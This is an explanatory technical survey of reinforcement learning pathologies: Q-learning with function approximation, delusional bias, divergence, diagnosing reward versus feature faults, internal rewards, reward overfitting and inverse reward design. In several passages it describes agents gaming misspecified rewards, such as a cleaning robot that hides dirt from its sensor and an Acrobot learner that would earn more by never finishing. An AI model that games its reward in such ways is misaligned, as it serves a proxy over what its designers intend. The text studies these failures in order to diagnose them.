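Delusional bias arises because Q-learning bootstraps, meaning it learns from its own estimates. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that a learner can go wrong in a similar way without bootstrapping.

Their agent starts in state A and makes one choice. Left takes it through B and then D, for a total reward of 0. Right takes it through C and then E, for a total of 2. The features force B and E to share one value, and C and D to share another. The agent has no choice in any of those four states, so the shared values would be harmless if only the actions there mattered.

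The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the evaluation step, it fits values to the true expected returns of the states the current policy visits. In the greedy step, it compares the fitted values of B and C and sends the agent to the state with the higher value.

Suppose the true values are 0 for B, 2 for C, −1 for D and 3 for E, and the agent starts with the best policy, which is to go right. The fit correctly gives C a value of 2 and E a value of 3. But B shares its value with E, so it also gets 3, and the greedy step switches the policy to left. Now the fit correctly gives B a value of 0 and D a value of −1. But C shares its value with D, so it also gets −1, and left still looks better. The agent goes left from then on and earns 0 instead of 2.

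The behaviour depends on the order in which the rewards arrive along each path. Young and Sutton's three versions have the same totals:

| True values of B, D | True values of C, E | Fitted B and C while going left | Fitted B and C while going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches forever |
| 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps its first choice |
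| 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

More exploration doesn't help in the third version. If the agent goes right a fraction ρ of the time, the fitted value of B is 3ρ and that of C is 3ρ − 1, so left is ahead by 1 for every ρ.

The features can represent the best policy, since any weights that give C a higher value than B make the agent go right. They can also represent that policy's values exactly in every state it visits. But no single set of weights does both, because weights that match those values give B a value of 3 and C a value of 2.

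Every target here is a real return, unlike in Lu and colleagues' example, where the learner pursues a return it can't get. But the fit minimizes error only on the states the current policy visits, while the greedy step also uses the value of a state that policy never visits. A learner could therefore have no error on its own data and still choose the worse path.

Bootstrapping doesn't fix this. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning 30 times on each version, with random actions 5% of the time. It switched back and forth between the paths in the first version and settled on one or the other in the second. In the third, it leaned towards the better path early on, but consistently ended up on the worse one as its evaluation improved.

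Young and Sutton also trained small neural networks on similar tasks in which no two states had the same input. With four hidden units, the agents learned to perform well in every version, though very slowly in the third. With two hidden units, most of the 30 agents in the third version settled on the worse path, and seven ended with nearly equal estimates and kept switching. More capacity was enough to solve the problem in these tasks, but Young and Sutton expect many real environments to be too large for an agent to represent fully.

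Methods that adjust the policy directly, using complete returns and no value estimates, avoid this problem because the best policy they can represent is always a possible convergence point. Their updates are noisier, which is one reason people use value estimates.

### Exact features are not enough

Both examples rely on features that can't represent every correct value. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, give an example without that limitation. Their task has two states, two actions and two features. One of the features is the correct Q-value itself, so weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly.

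Three training runs of a linear version of a deep Q-network started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run returned to exactly those weights. Another settled on a worse policy, and the third ended up alternating between two worse policies.

Gopalan and Thoppe explain this by dividing the possible weights into regions, so that all the weights in a region give the same greedy policy. In each region, the average update pulls the weights towards one point. A poor policy can sustain itself if that point is inside the policy's own region, as with Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the policy can keep switching if the point is outside it.

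### Divergence and convergence

Sometimes the weights don't settle, in the simplest case because the learning rate is too large for the features. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) has an example with one state, one action, no reward and a single feature equal to 10. The correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 10w − 10w = −w, so a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weight by 0.5 × (−w) × 10 = −5w. A weight of 1 becomes −4, then 16, then −64. With any learning rate below 0.2, the weight would converge to 0.

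*Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2023) describes a classic example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a smaller learning rate doesn't help. Two states have feature values of 1 and 2, there are no rewards, and the only action always leads to the second state. With γ = 0.9, and before multiplying by the learning rate, an update in the first state changes the weight w by 1 × (1.8w − w) = 0.8w, and one in the second changes it by 2 × (1.8w − 2w) = −0.4w. If the learner trains on both states equally often, the weight grows without limit. It would shrink if fewer than a third of the updates came from the first state. That would happen if the agent followed its own path, because it leaves the first state at once and never returns.

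Convergence proofs need conditions that rule such cases out. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) assumes that the learner collects data with a fixed policy. In the corrected version, the average square of any weighted sum of the features under that policy's actions must be more than 2γ² times its average square under the greedy actions, whatever weights define the greedy policy. If the feature vector has the same length for every action, this is possible only when γ is below 1/√2 (about 0.71). The paper says the condition will "seldom be met in practice", though learning may still converge without it.

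A weaker result, that the weights stay bounded, needs no such limit on γ. Meyn proved it in 2024 for a suitable exploration rule. The agent favours actions with higher estimates, but its choice probabilities change smoothly, and it becomes less sensitive to differences in the estimates as the weights grow. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on Meyn's proof and shows how fast the weights approach a bounded set, though they may keep moving within it.

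Q-learning may also fail to converge even when its features can represent the correct Q-values exactly. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) proves that convergence can't be guaranteed in general under the usual exploration rules, using a two-feature example in which the weights 1 and 0 give the correct Q-values. According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025), Mehta and Meyn have also built examples with exact features in which the equation that linear Q-learning is meant to solve has several solutions.

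Other researchers change the algorithm. Carvalho and colleagues compute each target by trying every action over several steps, which requires a simulator or a learned model. Looking four steps ahead was enough to stop the divergence in the two-state example. With a long enough lookahead, their method converges arbitrarily close to the weights that best fit the correct Q-values. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xi, Garcia and Momčilović, 2025) proves convergence for another modified algorithm, but its guarantee for the resulting policy still includes a term for the features' approximation error.

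Even the best available fit can produce a bad policy. In Lu and colleagues' example, the correct Q-value of going on is 2 in every state, while stopping is worth 0.5 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. A least-squares fit to these values, with the same visits as before, gives w₁ = 1.12 and w₂ = 0.43. The agent then goes on from states 1 and 2 and stops in state 3, for a return of 0. Ordinary Q-learning had a return of 0.3, despite its delusional targets.

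### Fit and return in deep Q-learning

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied how often these failures occur, using eight tasks small enough for them to compute the correct Q-values. They trained neural networks of different sizes and compared the return of the learned policy, the largest error in the learned Q-values, and the error of the best fit each network could have represented.

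Smaller networks earned less, had larger errors, and often ended up well short of the best fit available to them. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on its own estimates has to represent all the intermediate Q-functions as well as the final one. Large networks had much less trouble. Across all the experiments with networks, only 0.9% of runs diverged, meaning that their largest Q-value grew to more than ten times what it should have been.

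In those comparisons the learner saw every state and action. When it had to learn from samples, it could also overfit. Too many training steps per sample lowered the return, and stopping each round of fitting at the right moment raised it modestly. The choice of training data mattered more. With networks of two 16-unit layers, the learner earned 0.19 of the expert's return when the fit weighted every state and action equally, and 0.42 when it replayed past experience, favoring large errors.

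These averages support using larger networks, but they don't show how reliably a better fit produces a better policy within a single task. The experiments are also seven years old, and the 0.9% figure applies to those tasks and networks.

More recent work gives reasons to keep measuring the return directly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that when noise in the estimates changes the chosen action, the agent also collects less useful data from then on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that estimates can spike and recover during training, damaging the policy without any visible change in the loss curve.

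## Telling a reward fault from a feature fault, and how each can hide the other

When a Q-learner behaves badly, the designer has to decide whether to rewrite the reward, add features or change the training. A bound on the total loss shows how much each kind of error can contribute.

### One bound for both faults

Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most δ at every step, and the learner's estimates are within ε of the correct Q-values for the proxy. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the learner's greedy policy. Write True(π) and Proxy(π) for a policy's return under each reward. Adding and subtracting two proxy returns splits the loss into three parts:

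True(π*) − True(π̂) = [True(π*) − Proxy(π*)] + [Proxy(π*) − Proxy(π̂)] + [Proxy(π̂) − True(π̂)]

Each outer bracket compares the returns of a single policy under the two rewards. The rewards differ by at most δ per step, so the returns differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). This bound is the reward half of a standard result, the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with a second term for errors in a model of the environment. A Q-learner that trains in the real environment has no model, so that term doesn't apply. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) gives a tighter version of the lemma.

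The middle bracket scores both policies on the proxy. No policy, including π*, can beat the proxy's own best policy, so this bracket is at most the loss from acting greedily on imperfect estimates, which is Singh and Yee's 2ε/(1 − γ). Adding the three limits gives

loss ≤ 2(δ + ε) / (1 − γ)

The loss can reach this limit. In an example with a single state and γ = 0.99, action a has a true reward of 1.2 and action b has 0. The proxy gives them 0.9 and 0.3, so δ = 0.3. The correct Q-values for the proxy are 90 and 89.4, and an estimate of 89.7 for both actions is within ε = 0.3 of each. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of b earns a discounted return of 0 instead of 120, a loss equal to the limit of 2 × 0.6/0.01 = 120.

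Better features and longer training can reduce ε, but they leave δ alone. Even a perfect fit allows a loss of 2δ/(1 − γ).

A large δ can still be harmless, because the two outer brackets often cancel. In the fork with two exits, the true step penalty was −1, and a penalty of −7 sent the agent to the bad exit. The three brackets are then

[6 − (−18)] + [−18 − (−17)] + [−17 − (−11)] = 24 − 1 − 6 = 17

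which is the loss in true return. With a penalty of −6 the agent takes the right branch, as it should. Now π* and π̂ are the same policy, so the brackets are 20, 0 and −20, and the loss is 0. The bound ignores this cancellation because it takes every bracket at its worst.

### Three measurements

Designers rarely know δ or ε, but they can often measure returns. The learned policy's true return, its proxy return, and the proxy return of a reference policy are enough for a useful test. The reference might be an exact solution of the task, a policy learned with richer features, or a hand-written policy.

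Suppose the learner's true return is poor. If a reference policy earns much more proxy reward than the learner, the learner has failed to maximise the reward it was given, and the features or the training are at fault. If an exact solution earns no more proxy reward than the learner, the reward is at fault.

| Case | True return | Proxy return | Reference's proxy return | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
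| Fork, step penalty −7 | −11 | −17 | −17 (exact solution) | Reward |
| Pac-Man, 80% of ghosts scared | 60 | 60 | 160 (features that tell ghosts apart) | Features |
| Lu and colleagues' four states | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 (always go on) | Features and training |

In the last row, the best policy the features allow earns 0.5, so the features account for 1.5 of the missing 1.7 points and the training for the other 0.2. Osei's cleaning robot delivered nothing but scored 23 on the sensor, against 24 for a hand-written covering policy, which suggests that the fault was mainly in the reward.

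A hand-written reference policy supports weaker conclusions than an exact solution. If it earns more proxy reward than the learner, the learner has certainly not found the best policy for the proxy. If it earns less, the learner may still be far from that best policy.

An older version of the test uses a human pilot as the reference. Andrew Ng's lecture slides on debugging a helicopter controller describe an algorithm that learns to fly in a simulator by minimising a cost, such as the squared distance from the desired position. The helicopter should fly well if the simulator is accurate, the algorithm actually minimises the cost, and minimising the cost amounts to flying correctly. If it flies much worse than the pilot, at least one of these assumptions is false.

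In his draft book *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng calls the comparison the Optimization Verification test and recommends it wherever a program learns an approximate score and then searches for something that scores high. According to *Optimization Verification for Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions*, a summary on the study-notes site 1cademy, the test compares the reward for the pilot's flight with the reward for the algorithm's worse flight. If the pilot's flight has the higher reward, the algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function does.

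The second half of that rule can mislead. Suppose the pilot's flight has a true return of 8 and a proxy return of 5, while the algorithm's flight has a true return of 3 and a proxy return of 6. The proxy ranks the two flights wrongly, so by the rule the fault is in the reward. But the flight with the highest proxy return might have a true return of 10, in which case a better algorithm would also have solved the problem. Only an exact or nearly exact solution can rule this out.

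### When only people can judge the true return

Booth, Knox and colleagues acknowledge in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that the true measure of a task is often hard to specify, and that their method for studying rewards wouldn't readily apply without one. When there is no such measure, the designer has to ask people how well the agent did.

Comparing two proxy returns doesn't require a judge, so this part of the test can still show that the learner is falling short on its own reward. In Ng's version, people only have to say which of two flights is better, which is easier than scoring each one.

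If people dislike what they see and the learner has maximised its proxy, the test doesn't show whether the reward or the people's judgement is wrong. The opposite error, where people approve of bad behaviour, is harder to notice. Someone who watches the cleaning robot through the same camera that feeds its sensor will also mistake covered dirt for a clean floor, so their ratings will agree with the proxy and the test won't reveal a fault.

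Noisy judgments can also make the worse policy look better. If judges pick the better of two policies in 60% of comparisons, the worse one will still win a majority of 25 independent comparisons about 15% of the time.

### Two faults at once

The test is most useful when both faults are present, because fixing one of them may change nothing.

In the Pac-Man example where 80% of ghosts are scared, advancing on a ghost is truly worth +200 if it is scared and −500 if it isn't, and retreating is worth 0. Suppose the programmer dropped the minus sign, so advancing on a dangerous ghost earns +500, and the features also don't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The table shows the average true points per ghost for each combination of reward and features.

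| Reward for a dangerous ghost | Features that treat ghosts alike | Features that tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| +500 (wrong) | 60 | 60 |
| −500 (correct) | 60 | 160 |

If the programmer corrects only the sign, the single estimate for advancing falls from 260 to 60, which is still positive, so Pac-Man keeps advancing on every ghost. If the programmer adds only the missing feature, Pac-Man can tell the ghosts apart but has no reason to avoid either kind. After either repair, the programmer could easily conclude that they had fixed the wrong thing.

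The three measurements reveal both faults, but only one at a time, so the test has to be repeated after each repair. At first, the true return is 60 and the proxy return is 260, the highest possible, so the reward is at fault. Once the reward's sign is corrected, the proxy return is 60 and a reference with better features earns 160, so the features are at fault.

Poor features can also protect a designer from a wrong reward. Suppose 60% of ghosts are scared, and the designer wants Pac-Man to clear the maze, so chasing a scared ghost is really worth −50. The proxy reward still gives +200 for it, and dangerous ghosts are worth −500 under both rewards. With the coarse features, the estimate for advancing is −80, as before, so Pac-Man retreats from every ghost. Retreating loses nothing and is the best he could do under the true reward.

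Once Pac-Man has features that tell ghosts apart, he starts chasing the scared ones. His proxy return rises from 0 to 120 points per ghost, while his true return falls from 0 to −30. The fault is in the reward, though the designer might blame the new features. Before they were added, Pac-Man behaved well only because he failed to maximise the proxy reward. The warning sign was that he earned far less of it than a reference policy could.

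DeepMind attributes specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and treats reward design and algorithm design as separate jobs. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but the behaviour depends on the reward and the algorithm together, and a designer can deliberately exploit this.

### A different reward for a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a limited agent should often have a different reward from the one its designer cares about. They separate the designer's objective reward, which is the true reward, from the internal reward that the agent maximises. Another paper, Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, defines the optimal reward problem, which is to choose the internal reward R that maximises

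True(the behaviour the agent produces when given R)

The best internal reward can't do worse than the designer's own reward, which is one of the candidates. According to the 2010 paper, another reward does strictly better for many limited agents.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird sees its own position, whether it is hungry, and whether it is on the same square as the worm, but it can't see the worm from a distance or remember where it has looked. It learns a model of the environment and plans with it, treating these observations as if they were complete states.

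The true reward is 1 for each worm. The internal reward adds a bonus for novelty:

internal reward = w₁ · (has just eaten) + w₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action on that square. Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led to the most worms and found w₁ = 0.147 and w₂ = 0.989. They then ran each agent for 200,000 steps, 200 times.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
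|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| True reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Tuned internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

With the true reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, probably because it kept returning to the corridor where it had first eaten. Its model assigned a small probability to finding a worm there, but no worm could appear there until the bird had eaten one elsewhere. With the novelty bonus, the bird visited all three corridors and scored about 65% as much as the agent with a memory.

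The bird with the true reward has a feature fault by the three-measurement test, since its reward is correct and a better-informed agent earns far more. The obvious repair is to give the bird a memory. Changing the reward instead compensates for the missing memory and may take fewer resources.

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. It proves that a well-chosen reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model. You choose the scores you want the actions to have, then work backwards through the Bellman equation to find rewards that produce them. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, going left was worth 5 and going right was worth 9. An agent whose model wrongly predicts that going right ends the task will go left, but a reward of 9 for going right restores the correct choice. The proof needs a separate reward for every observation and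 action. It also assumes that someone can find the right scores, which is most of the original problem.

### Why the advantage should shrink

An agent that already maximises the true return can't gain from any other reward. Sorg and colleagues therefore conjecture that the advantage of using a different reward disappears when the agent has no limits.

This also fits another of their experiments, in which the bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it acted at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, it could always plan far enough ahead to reach a worm, and the true reward led to optimal behaviour. In between, a tuned reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

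They also tested a Q-learner with features on Acrobot, in which a two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint and the learner has to swing the tip above a line by applying torque at the elbow. The true reward is −1 per step. The features divide each of the arm's angles and speeds into k bins. The best internal reward was roughly −0.1 + h, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 to 1. The episode ends at h = 0.5. This internal reward improved performance at every resolution they tried except k = 2, where the features were too coarse for the learner to use the height.

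Under that reward, a tip held at h = 0.4 earns 0.3 per step with no discounting, so a learner that could keep the tip just below the line would earn more by never finishing. Sorg and colleagues' learner didn't get stuck this way, at least not often enough to spoil its results. A more capable learner might, much as a far-sighted agent circles a checkpoint. A reward tuned for a limited agent therefore needs checking again whenever the agent improves.

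### Rewards that suit one learner

The same dependence causes trouble when designers tune a reward by trial and error without noticing that they are tuning it to one particular learner. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it produces good behaviour with the learner the designer used, but another reward does better across learners in general.

The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent's true performance is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

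They trained Q-learners on 5,196 such reward functions with different settings, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the true score over all of training. The rankings from different settings barely agreed. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another at γ = 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at γ = 0.8.

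One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs of 2,000 episodes each, its average score was between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

Some of this might not be overfitting to the learner, because the discount factor also affects which behaviour is optimal. But the correlation between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 was also only 0.11, and the learning rate doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal. The scores depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how good its final policy is, so two rewards might rank differently here and still lead to the same final behaviour.

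Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions written by people, all of which specified the task correctly in its easier layouts. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the true measure.

The participants, 30 researchers and students with experience of reinforcement learning, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone, but 97% of participants added something to it.

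Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by solving the task almost exactly for it and scoring the resulting policy on the true measure. This check didn't use the participant's learner, so any shortfall comes from the reward or the discount factor. Sixteen of the 30 submissions failed in at least some layouts. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for neither and −1 for both. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants had rated how good each condition seemed, without working out how much total reward the agent could collect by staying in it.

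Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with a deep Q-learner and submitted one that scored 1,031. This definition is broad, since someone with four candidate rewards and three algorithms has many chances to meet it.

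Tuned rewards may carry over better between environments than between learners. In two of Sorg and colleagues' other grids, the agent's model was wrong in one part of the map, in one case because it couldn't tell two squares apart. The best internal rewards penalised places where the model predicted badly, so the agent avoided them. Performance hardly changed when each grid's tuned reward was used in the other. But both grids had the same agent, with the same kind of weakness.

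Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the second version freely and still judge the result by the first.

### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

The reward sometimes hardly matters in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new while it trains. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on plainly wrong rewards and often got good behaviour.

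One of their tasks is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling over. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a dataset of medium quality, an algorithm called ATAC produced these results:

| Reward in training | Average steps before the episode ended (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|
| True | 808 |
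| True, with falls removed from the data | 840 |
| Zero | 1,000 |
| Random | 999 |
| Negated | 998 |

The robots in the recorded data lasted 457 steps on average. The second row is a control, because Li and colleagues had also removed the falls from the data for the three wrong rewards. Removing the falls made little difference on this dataset, but on a dataset of random behaviour it raised the figure for the true reward from 79 steps to 567.

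Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to anything the data don't cover. In Hopper, recording stops when the robot falls, so the robot can stay within the data for long only by staying upright.

Pessimism can override a negated reward. Suppose each step upright earns −1 and γ = 0.99, so staying up forever is worth −100. To an ordinary learner, falling at once is worth only −1, so it falls. A pessimistic learner has no data on what follows a fall and might value what follows at −200. Falling is then worth −1 + 0.99 × (−200) = −199, so it stays up.

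Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises its given reward subject to staying within the data. If every policy that does this is also nearly optimal under the true reward, then the true loss is small even if δ is large. They call this condition positive data bias. It can hold for data from poor policies, as long as the worst attempts are cut short.

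The effect disappears without that bias. In HalfCheetah, a running task, every recorded episode lasts 1,000 steps, so longer survival can't indicate better running. On the random HalfCheetah dataset, conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 30.7 with the true reward and −5.4 with the negated one, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. More varied data also weaken the effect, because the learner can stay within the data in more ways, including bad ones.

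The algorithm also matters. On a medium-quality dataset for a two-legged walker, the walker stayed up for nearly the full 1,000 steps with every wrong reward when trained with ATAC, but CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with an all-zero reward and 14.5 with the negated reward.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose settings in these experiments. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the one with the best true score, which someone with only the wrong reward couldn't have done.

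They suggest checking offline results by deliberately training on wrong rewards. If an agent does just as well when every reward is zero, its good behaviour is no evidence that the original reward is right, and that reward may fail once an agent can explore outside the data.

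## Rewards written as weighted features: unseen terrain, driving and robots

Designers often write a reward function in the same form as a linear Q-function, as a weighted sum of features:

reward = w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + … + wₙ·φₙ

The designer chooses the reward weights, and training doesn't change them. Without discounting, a route's return is the sum of each weight times the total of its feature along the route. If grass has a weight of −3 per square and dirt −1, a route over two squares of grass and four of dirt has a return of −10.

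If a feature is zero on every route the designer tests, its weight doesn't affect behaviour in those tests, so the designer can't notice that the weight is wrong.

### A robot that has never met lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on ground with only grass and dirt. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never thought of.

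Suppose Alice's test yard has two routes to the target, one across three squares of grass and the other across five squares of dirt. Her weights per square are −3 for grass, −1 for dirt and 0 for lava. The grass route is worth −9 and the dirt route −5, so the robot takes the dirt route, as she wants.

In a new yard, the robot can go round on five squares of dirt or take a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of lava. The shortcut has a total reward of −2 and the way round −5, so the robot drives into the lava. With a lava weight of −10, the shortcut would total −12 and the robot would go round. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour in the test yard.

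### Working back to the intended weights

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and they call the problem of inferring the true reward this way "inverse reward design". They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to behaviour with a high true return in the training environment.

Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the feature totals of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The assumption becomes

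P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Suppose there are six possible reward functions. Dirt is always −1, grass is −1 or −3, and lava is −10, 0 or +10. All six are equally likely at first, and β = 1. Three of them send the robot over the grass in the test yard, and the other three send it over the dirt.

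Alice's reward sends it over the dirt. If the true grass weight is −3, the probability that she writes this reward is

e⁻⁵ / (3e⁻⁵ + 3e⁻⁹) = 0.327

If the true grass weight is −1, the grass route is really worth −3, and the probability is

e⁻⁵ / (3e⁻⁵ + 3e⁻³) = 0.040

So the robot should be 89% confident that grass is worth −3. The numerators are equal because the dirt route has no grass on it, so the difference comes from Z. If grass were worth only −1, the grass route would have been better, and Alice would probably have written a reward that made the robot take it.

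The lava weight doesn't appear in either calculation, so each of its three values keeps a probability of one third. The robot has learned only about grass, which is all that Alice's tests provide evidence about.

A higher β means the robot trusts the designer more. At β = 2 its confidence about grass rises to 98%, and at β = 0 it learns nothing from the written reward. The probabilities for lava stay at one third each in both cases.

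### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that the lava weight is uncertain doesn't help if the robot maximises expected reward. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, so the shortcut's expected reward is still −2 and the robot still takes it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is −12, while the way round scores −5 whatever the lava weight is, so the robot goes round.

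When the robot picks the action with the best worst case, its choice can depend on where zero is set on the reward scale, which doesn't matter in ordinary planning. Suppose there are two sampled sets of weights. The first action is worth 5 under one set and 2 under the other, and the second action is worth 1 and 3. The worst cases are 2 and 1, so the robot picks the first action. Subtracting the second action's features from both actions leaves the difference between them unchanged under each set, but the first action is now worth 4 and −1, and the second is worth 0 under both. The worst cases become −1 and 0, so the robot picks the second action.

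The robot therefore needs a reference point. In a pilot comparison, the best choice was the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training ones. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked much better than taking it over a whole route, where a single sampled set of weights has to give a low reward to every dangerous kind of square.

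### The Lavaland experiments

The experiments used small grid maps and measured how often the robot's route touched lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On lava, the first sensor indicated grass and the second indicated the target. Rewards based on either sensor work equally well in training, but they assign different values to lava. When the robot planned for the worst case, it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

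The two harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares. In the other, a classifier first labelled every square as one of those three types, and the reward depended on the label.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the robot avoided lava reliably when it had terrain features, and also avoided it with the raw numbers. A robot that took the written reward literally did worse. Both robots did much worse with the classifier. The classifier has to give lava one of its existing labels, so there is a fair chance it labels at least one lava square as the target.

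Z takes a lot of compute to calculate, because every term requires working out what the robot would do under another proxy. One shortcut is to use a random sample of proxies. Another is to adapt inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what the written reward would make it do in training, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from that.

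### Where the inference fails

A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also avoid good things. In the example, the robot would have gone around the lava even if lava had been worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a giant pot of gold as something good that such a robot would avoid.

The true reward, or something close to it, also has to be among the robot's candidate rewards. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. And if the sensors gave lava the same values as dirt, a case of state aliasing, every candidate reward would be the same for both. With no uncertainty to make it avoid the lava, the robot would drive into it.

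The method also requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind. Its simple model of the designer treats mistakes as random, but a designer may make the same kind of mistake every time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would be more useful than avoiding everything unfamiliar. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a version of this in which a program chooses a new test environment by estimating which one will reveal the most about the true weights. The designer then revises the reward to work there too.

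In Alice's case, the uncertainty is about 0.5 bits for grass and about 1.6 bits for lava, so the robot could learn more from a yard with lava than from another yard with grass.

He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car merging into another lane, whose reward had six weighted features. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution revised rewards in response to the program's environments, random ones, or ones chosen for being crowded. Revising rewards with the program's environments led to the fewest violations on seven tests, such as colliding or leaving the road. In some of the environments the experts rated most revealing, the car violated none of those tests. In a few, it narrowly missed a collision, which a test for collisions wouldn't have caught.

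The program can propose only what its simulator can generate. If the simulator has no lava, the designer will never hear about it.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Most designers find the weights by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Eight groups of authors explained how they had designed their reward. All eight had written a weighted sum and then changed the weights or features until the car drove acceptably, which risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues later measured.

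Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which don't require training anything. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, not for results | 13 of 19 had shaping rewards |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
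| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts too many crashes | All 9 |
| Loopholes | Training finds bad behaviour that pays | No catastrophic ones |
| Missing features | Something that matters has no weight | For example, passenger comfort |
| Redundant features | Two features count the same thing | For example, collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to the learner | All 8 that answered |
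| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task | 9 of 10 |

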